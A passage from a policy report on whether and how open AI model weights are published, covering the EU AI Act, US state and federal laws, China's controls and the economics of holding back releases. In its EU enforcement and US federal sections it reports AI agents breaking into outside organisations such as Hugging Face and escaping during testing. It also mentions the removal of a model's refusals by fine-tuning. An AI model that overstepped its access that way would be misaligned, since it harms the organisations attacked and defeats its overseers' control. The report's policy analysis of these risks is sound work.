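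Companies that don't plan to publish weights have also slowed down for safety reasons. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. These decisions suggest that a safety process can cause real delays at a leading developer. They are weaker evidence about publication, because a company can resume paused training at any time but may permanently lose users to a free competitor if it withholds weights.

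There is no well-documented case in which a developer planned to publish a model's weights, found that the model exceeded a limit set in advance, and permanently kept the weights private. The closest case is Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed, but the company gave both security and performance as reasons. Ma includes DeepSeek among the companies that have delayed releasing their weights, but names no model that DeepSeek held back.

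Such cases may exist without outsiders knowing. A company that finds a dangerous ability can offer the model through an API instead, and has little to gain by announcing that it had planned to publish the weights. DeepSeek could make such decisions visible by publishing a short notice whenever its committee refuses a release, with the area of risk and the tier but no technical details. Without such notices, outsiders will see only the models that passed and won't be able to tell whether the committee is strict or approves everything.

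## What laws and governments require before weights are published

A company's safety policy binds only that company, which can change it, while a law can also cover developers that have made no commitments. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. California and New York mainly require disclosure. The US federal review apparently excludes open-weight models, and China has discussed limits but hasn't adopted any.

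The European and state laws apply above a certain amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What must happen before release | Are open weights exempt? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | The developer assesses and reduces serious risks | Not at this level; smaller models are partly exempt | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
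| California | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties for large companies | The developer publishes a report on the model | No | The state attorney general |
| New York | Large developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | The state attorney general and a new state office |
| US federal government | Companies that take part in a voluntary review | The government reviews the model | Apparently yes | The administration, without a specific law |
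| China | Mainly companies that offer hosted AI services | No known test specific to publishing weights | There is no rule to be exempt from | Several government bodies |

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act sets duties for anyone who puts a "general-purpose" AI model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, images or video. Offering a model for download or through an API counts as putting it on the market, and the rules also cover companies based outside the EU.

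All these developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, exempts open-source models from the last two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's structure and use. A qualifying developer outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint an EU representative.

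Many models that people call open source would not qualify for the exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The main GLM-5.3 licence, which requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review, would probably fail too. Z.ai's smaller Flash model has the MIT licence and would meet this part of the test.

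The exemption ends if a model has systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. *Recital 104* states that an open licence is then not enough to excuse the developer. This makes sense because the exemption is based on the transparency that open models provide, and transparency doesn't stop anyone from misusing them.

The law presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations. A common rule of thumb for training computation is:

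$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a recent large model. The *Deep Ignorance* models used about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is below even the general-purpose threshold, so the law largely does not apply to small research models like these.

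A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Open-weight developers could use this argument to avoid the strictest duties, because their models usually trail the best closed ones by a few months. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wanted those duties to reach only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Raising it would exempt many harmless models, but a developer could then publish a model just behind the frontier with few checks, and nobody could recall it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it should take published weights into account when it does.

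### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are broad, so the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out a detailed way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models, has signed.

The safety and security chapter comes close to the kind of commitment that published weights need. A signatory may release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later improvements in the model's abilities, and people disabling the safeguards.

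Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, including by fine-tuning it, and must work with at least as much skill as the attackers the company is worried about. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations, more than twice as long as Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3. It also requires independent testers unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

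The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. A filter on the company's servers therefore shouldn't justify publishing the weights. One safeguard the Code gives as an example is not offering the weights for download at first.

The Code lets a company skip some of the work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either predate the Code or have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A dangerous model therefore doesn't qualify just because it is already public. A simple marginal-risk test allows small increases in risk to build up from one model to the next. The Code's conditions should slow this, because a model that skipped part of the assessment probably couldn't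 serve as the next reference.

The timing requirements are weaker. A signatory has to give the AI Office its risk report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company doesn't need approval. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days late, as long as the company provides a shorter version first. People could therefore download the weights before any official had read the full report. The earlier notification lets the Office ask questions sooner, but doesn't guarantee it any time to object.

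Some companies open hosted access first, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, so the model is already on the market when they publish the weights. The Code requires a company to update its report before releasing a deliberate change to a model, and it lists the distribution strategy among the things that affect risk. A sensible reading is that publishing the weights requires a fresh assessment, but a company could argue that the model itself hasn't changed. A sentence requiring separate approval for published weights, like the one in DeepSeek's policy, would remove the ambiguity.

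### Security duties when a stronger model is public

Signatories also have to protect unreleased weights from theft. This duty ends once a model's weights are public, and it doesn't apply if the model's abilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

The second exception is reasonable for a model that is weaker in every way, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But suppose a company's model is slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall and much better at designing pathogens. If "inferior" refers to overall ability, the company could stop protecting weights that would give a thief something new. The Code's signatories are meant to interpret it with systemic risk in mind, which favours comparing each dangerous ability separately, but the exception doesn't specify this.

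The exception also lets one developer's release reduce another's duties, even if the first developer didn't sign the Code or follow EU law. As open models improve, closed models that were at the frontier a year earlier may lose the Code's protection against theft, although their owners still have commercial reasons to guard them.

### Where EU enforcement stands

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

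The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. This is sensible for a hosted model, which the company can fix during the discussions. If the weights are going to be published, the discussions have to happen before release to have much effect.

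The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai received a request.

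The first enforcement test of the EU AI Act concerns closed models. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because its definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. This gap matters much less for misuse of open weights, because publishing the weights puts the model on the market.

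In September, a spokesman for the European Commission said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open-weight model could remove the official download and stop European companies from selling access, but it could not delete the copies on private machines.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by late November. Uuk also describes an open letter that urged the EU to check developers' claims about computation and test results instead of relying on them. Outsiders can test published weights directly, but they can't easily work out how much computation a developer used to train them, and the law's main threshold depends on that number.

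Checking such claims requires staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

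### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws has a general exemption for open weights.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition because people who download a model can do all four. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can give testers the weights before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

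The developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys it. A company with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and follow a published safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation. But the law doesn't set a level of risk above which a company must keep the weights private, so a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model and accurately describes what it did may have complied.

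SB 53 also addresses marginal risk. It lets developers disregard the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside other large AI models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's open model gives the same answers. This works like a fixed baseline from before modern AI, but it covers only information, not skills such as exploiting software flaws.

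The law's threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach it, far more than developers usually report. Later training by the developer also counts toward the threshold, as Huxiu notes, so heavy reinforcement learning could bring a model closer. Still, the law may not cover some of the strongest open models because their developers trained them efficiently.

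New York's RAISE Act similarly defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53, because it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a company from publishing weights. The governor signed the act on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to the California law, and they dropped the ban. The Illinois law also covers developing a model, according to Huxiu, but its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

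### SB 1047 and the shutdown problem

California had earlier tried a stricter approach. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely. In the first version of the bill, a full shutdown included copies of the model and versions derived from it, which no developer could promise for published weights.

Legislators then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. This let developers comply, but the duty did almost nothing about published weights, because a company could switch off its own servers and satisfy the law while thousands of other people kept running the model.

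Another part of the bill would have done more by barring developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a version derived from it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers would therefore have had to consider what others might turn a model into before publishing it. Someone who fine-tuned the model would have become responsible as its developer only after spending more than $10 million and using a very large amount of computation. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so the original developer would have remained responsible for assessing such changes.

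Open-source supporters objected that this could make companies responsible for what strangers do. That concern is fair for small changes with unpredictable effects, but less persuasive for the removal of refusals, which any developer can now foresee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models instead of on how people use them.

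### US federal policy

The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing AI models before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that little about the programme is public, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against rumoured restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to that campaign.

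MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that a company's decision to publish weights shouldn't excuse it from reducing risk. Meta, for example, would need to test the models it planned to publish as carefully as those it kept closed. He calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten export controls against a company that refused.

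The exclusion leaves out the releases that an early review would help most, since the first independent tests of an open model may come after people have downloaded it. Reviewers can test the model without safeguards and advise against publishing it, so testing is useful even though anyone can remove the safeguards.

US export controls have also treated published weights more lightly. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). By July 2026, people in Washington were discussing bans on open models from particular countries, or labels showing where a model came from.

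Three bills in Congress would create a more formal system, but none has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main approach | What it could mean for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Blocking would help only if the regulator acted before publication |
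| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | Officials could refuse before anyone had a copy |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions | Early access for evaluators, but perhaps little liability for deliberate misuse by others |

The last column gives the likely effect of each approach if it applied to open weights, which would depend heavily on how the final text defined a release. MONITOR's approach fits published weights best because the regulator decides before publication. It also has the largest drawback, since a slow or overcautious regulator could keep useful models from researchers and small companies. To limit that drawback, a publication licence could have a deadline after which the regulator must explain a refusal.

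SAFE AI's liability rule appears poorly suited to deliberate misuse of downloaded models. It would cover harm that a model does to an outsider without its developer intending it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When a criminal downloads a model and uses it to steal data, the criminal intends the harm, and holding the developer liable would require a separate rule about foreseeable misuse.

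### China's signs of tiered control

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or less formal means. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for controllability and better protection against losing control of AI.

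Open models help China in several ways. They attract users abroad while American chip controls limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve on their own machines. They also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to leading models. Cheung and Wang add that government, financial and military users can run an open model offline on secret data, and that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

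China may still tighten its controls. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive technology would stay closed or be released only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that people could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems.

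By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining tiers to a general audience. The Ministry of Commerce had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The meetings are the stronger evidence, because a ministry can act on its own concerns, while scholars' proposals are often not adopted. But officials also discussed punishing leaks and theft of AI technology, so their aim may be partly to keep valuable technology in China.

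Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to China's systems, or a demonstration that a model can help make a dangerous pathogen, could change the Chinese government's position. Fear of domestic dissidents is a less likely reason, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people. Officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China a few months to react.

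That expectation is risky for open weights. A warning from a closed American model would help Beijing block the next Chinese release, but not one that people had already downloaded. GLM-5.3 also suggests that the government tolerates quite strong hacking ability. For now, the evidence suggests selective limits on the most advanced models, while most open releases continue. A company may also keep a model closed for business reasons, as Alibaba probably did with the strongest Qwen 3.6, so a single closed model doesn't show that the rules have changed.

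### Foreign developers

The EU can fine a foreign developer but may struggle to collect if the company has no office or customers in Europe. It has more influence over companies that want European business. Several large European firms already use Chinese models, and Siemens has built Qwen into its industrial software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026). The same article reports that about 190 organisations signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. Although that code isn't about weights, this suggests that Chinese developers aren't eager to join voluntary European schemes.

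A developer outside the EU can also try to avoid EU obligations by clearly excluding European use in its licence. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, if another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. A German manufacturer, for example, could become responsible for assessing a model whose training data it had never seen.

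This closes a loophole for businesses, which will probably choose a different model or pay someone to do the assessment. It doesn't stop an attacker, who puts no product on the market and can ignore the licence.

### Who answers for a modified version

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification. These limits protect the many companies and researchers who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

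The one-third limit also leaves out almost everyone who removes safeguards. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the limit is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time. If each processor did 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the limit. A person could publish the altered model without becoming its provider under the AI Act, though other laws might still apply to what they did with it.

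Lowering the limit enough to cover such changes would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to read its records. A better rule would depend on what the modification does, and could hold people responsible for knowingly distributing a version made to help with serious crimes, however little computation they used. But many of these people are anonymous or abroad, so most of the practical responsibility has to stay with the original developer. The Code partly reflects this by requiring signatories to consider versions of their model with few or no safeguards.

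### What governments can ask of repositories and cloud hosts

MacCarthy argues that the government can enforce a ban on a dangerous open model through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Determined criminals might still find a copy, but ordinary businesses would stop using it, much as gun laws reduce the number of guns without eliminating them. He accepts that companies and servers outside US jurisdiction are harder to reach, and proposes cooperation with China.

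The comparison with guns is only partly convincing, because each gun has to be made and transported, while anyone with one copy of a model can make more. In an interview for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubted that American restrictions could keep capable models from attackers elsewhere. A ban would also take the model away from defenders who obey the law.

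A repository can find exact copies of a banned file automatically by comparing a short code computed from the file's contents. But fine-tuning or compressing the model changes that code, so the repository would need other ways to recognise altered versions. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. If checking each one took an hour, it would take 50 people a year to check them all. A law could more reasonably require repositories to act on specific reports, and to check first the popular models and those whose uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards.

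Cloud companies could refuse to offer a banned model through their own APIs, where they know which model they are running. But enforcing the ban on customers who rent chips and install their own software could mean inspecting confidential work.

Repositories would be more useful to governments before a model is published than after. A law could require large repositories to hold the first public upload of a very capable model until the developer showed that it had completed the required tests. The repository would only have to check for a certificate from the regulator, not judge the model's safety. A developer could avoid the check by publishing elsewhere, but would lose much of the audience that makes free release worthwhile.

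## Whether restraint works when other developers publish

No law or company promise binds every developer able to train a dangerous model. If a careful company keeps its weights private, a less careful one may publish an equally capable model a few months later. Attackers then have the same capabilities anyway, and the careful company loses users and influence.

The strongest objection to commitments on publishing weights is that other developers may publish anyway. A company acting alone can usually delay the spread of an ability by only a few months. That delay may still be worthwhile, and it gets much longer if other developers also hold back.

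### What a company loses by holding back

A developer that withholds its weights can still sell hosted access, but it loses the customers who need to run a model on their own machines. Many of them will not come back once they have fine-tuned a rival's model and built their software around it. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

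The company also loses influence over what other people build. If a developer that filters its training data stops publishing, researchers and businesses will adapt models from developers that don't filter theirs. The company can limit this loss by publishing weaker models and keeping only the dangerous ones private. Google, for example, publishes its Gemma models and keeps the stronger Gemini models private. This is harder for a startup whose reputation depends on giving away its best model.

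Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The higher score doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous in biology, but nothing would have stopped DeepSeek from publishing it if it had been.

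### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is deciding whether to withhold a model. There is an 80 percent chance that a rival will publish an equal one after 5 months, and a 20 percent chance that nobody will within 24 months. Counting only those 24 months, withholding the model delays public access by an average of:

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 24 = 8.8 \text{ months}$$

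The value of the delay to society is roughly:

$$\text{value} = T(h - b) + R$$

Here $T$ is the length of the delay in months, $h$ is the harm it prevents each month, and $b$ is the benefit that people lose each month by not having the weights. $R$ is the later harm that defenders prevent by using the delay to prepare.

If $h$ is $30 million and $b$ is $20 million, each month of delay is worth $10 million, and the average delay is worth $88 million before counting $R$. If $b$ is $35 million instead, each month costs society $5 million, and a longer delay adds to the loss unless defenders use it well. The prospect of a rival's release therefore reduces the value of a good delay but doesn't by itself make the delay a bad idea.

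Suppose the company would lose $150 million in business to the rival if it waited. Society would lose much less, because the rival would gain most of the customers the company lost. A company that considered only its profits would therefore publish, even though the public would be $88 million better off if it waited.

The average also doesn't show how long defenders are likely to have. Suppose they could prevent another $60 million of harm by repairing software before anyone publishes. If the repairs take four months, defenders finish in time whether or not a rival publishes. If the repairs take six months, they finish in time only if no rival publishes, which happens in one case out of five, so $R$ falls to $12 million.

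In biology, a small chance of disaster could outweigh all these figures. If public weights added a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that caused $500 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $50 million a month.

### If the other developers hold back too

An 80 percent chance of a rival release could come from four rivals, each with a one-in-three chance of publishing after 5 months. The table shows what happens as some of them agree to hold back and keep their word.

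| Rivals still free to publish | Chance that at least one publishes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 8.8 months |
| 3 | 70% | 10.6 months |
| 2 | 56% | 13.4 months |
| 1 | 33% | 17.7 months |
| None | 0% | 24 months |

The first rival to join adds just under two months, and the last adds more than six, so an agreement that leaves out one capable developer loses much of its value. The figures in the table are calculated as if rivals decide independently, but real companies watch one another and may answer to the same government.

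Each company also sacrifices less when all of them hold back, because no rival gives away an equal model. But users lose more, since they could go two years without a downloadable model at that level, and the closed providers would face less competition. The broader arguments for openness matter most here.

### Spreading power beyond a few companies

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article). Berkeley's Ion Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

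Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to this argument on X in August 2026. He agreed that open weights help somewhat but called them "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because power would shift to whoever has the most chips. He also rejected the assumption that regulation must concentrate power. He wrote that courts can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

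Amodei is right that free weights are of little use to someone who cannot afford to run them. But many companies rent out chips, and a customer can move the same weights from one company to another. With a closed model, the developer alone decides who may use it and at what price. Open weights therefore limit the power of model developers, though they do little to limit the power of chip owners.

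This is a good reason to keep capable open models available, but a weaker reason to publish each new model immediately, since a model several months old still gives customers an alternative. If power comes mainly from having the best model, open models that trail it won't spread that power much.

### Foreign suppliers and cheaper access

Open weights also protect countries against a foreign company or government cutting off their access. Özcan and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral presents its open models as helping France gain sovereignty in AI.

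But a country can also become dependent on free models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage abroad. It warns that the models carry security weaknesses and the party's ideology into foreign systems. It cites a finding that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

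A supplier of open weights has less leverage than a hosted supplier, because users can keep running and retraining the version they have. They still depend on the supplier for the next version, and a weakness hidden in the weights can be very hard to find. A country would be more independent if it could choose among open models from several places.

A simpler argument for publishing is that open models usually cost less, so more people can use them. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects and looked instead to open-source software, which, by one study's estimate, will contribute about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. That comparison is loose, because large models need expensive chips and most software doesn't. Many of the uses where price matters most, such as sorting a company's documents, don't require a model with dangerous abilities.

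### The case for American open models

Hedlin argues that the United States should lead in open models so that it can make them safer. Safety research can require a lot of computing power, and by one estimate the United States has 75 percent of the world's capacity. American developers could find safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them through their own releases. The government could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

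Hedlin proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, and pay only when they deliver open models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models where they suit the work, and closed developers would sell American rivals the right to train on their models' answers.

The main difficulty is that attackers can ignore a safer American model and download a more dangerous Chinese one. Hedlin's plan would reduce misuse only if other developers adopted the safeguards or lost so many users that they published less. Nobody yet has an adequate safeguard against the use of these models for hacking. The payment is the most promising part of the plan because a developer could earn money by making a model safe enough to publish, instead of losing customers while it did the extra work.

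### The dispute between Huang and Amodei

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded on 24 July by sharing Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Huang argued that open models improve safety and cybersecurity, help AI advance and spread faster, and "enable sovereignty".

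The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, including Microsoft and Meta, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by early August.

The signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Relying on a few of them would create single points of failure, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. They compared open models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet.

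Amodei replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them.

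Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. He was especially worried about biology, where an attack could come quickly and a defence could take years. He wrote that "questions like this should be empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing", and he wanted the tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

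The signatories have a good point about research, since outsiders have found serious weaknesses in safeguards by studying published weights. But the comparison with software fails when someone finds a weakness. People misusing a model won't switch to the repaired version, so the research mainly helps developers make their next model safer.

Amodei's testing proposal is reasonable, but the same test could affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model might pass because of its provider's filters, while an equally capable open model would fail without them. Supporters of open models could fairly worry that this would amount to a ban on open frontier models. But the open model does carry more risk, and for the most severe harms that justifies different outcomes.

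Amodei has also supported stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, which he says would help smaller competitors. But developers could then publish the weights of a dangerous model after only the weaker tests. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models in hacking and could still build complete browser exploits. Judging models by what they can do instead of how far they trail, as Remler advises, would hold such models to the stricter tests.

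Both executives have money at stake. Anthropic competes with free models, while wider use of them could increase sales of Nvidia's chips (Shepard, 2026). Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China. The disagreement later reached the White House, where Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings about AI (Stan, 2026).

Amodei's chip policy would slow Chinese developers, and so would his proposal to crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the two measures doubled the rival's time in the example from 5 months to 10, the average delay would rise from 8.8 months to 12.8. The measures might also make China less willing to cooperate on testing, which Amodei says must be global to work.

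### Shared thresholds

Few enough developers can train a leading open model that an agreement among them is conceivable. Remler counts at least seven in China, and the American companies and Mistral bring the total to roughly a dozen. These developers would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, measure them with the same tests, and set a limit that doesn't rise with each release.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal standards bodies work too slowly. They acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, appeared more interested in particular applications than in frontier models.

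Each company would also fear being the only one to keep its promise. It could reserve the right to publish once an equally dangerous open model was available, so that it didn't lose users for nothing. But one company's breach would then free all the others to publish. An outside body should have to confirm that the two models are equally dangerous before any company can use the exception. Governments would probably also need to approve the arrangement, since an agreement among competitors to withhold products could break competition law.

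Slowing only the best closed models would not solve the problem. In late July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei, who signed, prefers a version that leaves developers behind the frontier free to catch up. That would help competition, but it could also let open models match closed ones sooner, leaving defenders less time between an ability's first appearance and its release in an open model.

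### Mutual testing

A shared threshold is of little use if each company tests only its own models. Few companies would hand unreleased weights to a competitor, so government institutes or an independent laboratory would be better placed to test them. These testers would need the weights themselves, enough time for worst-case testing, and the right to warn the public if the developer ignored a bad result.

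British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were published, but this was a modest start because they had only limited hosted access.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an organisation similar to FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers, and Amodei supports the idea. The organisation could use its members' fees to pay expert testers. It would have to include Chinese companies to cover most of the strongest open models, but those companies would have little reason to trust a body run by their American competitors.

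### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments could bind companies that have made no safety commitments. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments.

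The summit produced no limit on publishing weights. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks had also left out American controls on chip exports.

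An incident channel with Beijing is of limited use after an attack that uses a published model, because nobody can recall the weights. The channel would be more useful if one government used it to warn the other before a dangerous release, or to share details of software flaws that a new model had found.

The dialogue could eventually go further. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the next topic should be developers' duties before release. But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power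 politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). For now, an exchange of testing methods therefore seems much more likely than a binding limit.

An agreement to limit publication would be easier to check than one to limit training, which a company can do in secret. Anyone can see that weights have been published, download them, and test whether the model exceeds the agreed threshold. That test comes too late to undo the release, so the agreement would also need to require testing beforehand and set a penalty large enough to discourage cheating. A government might also let a company publish a model and then claim that thieves had leaked it.

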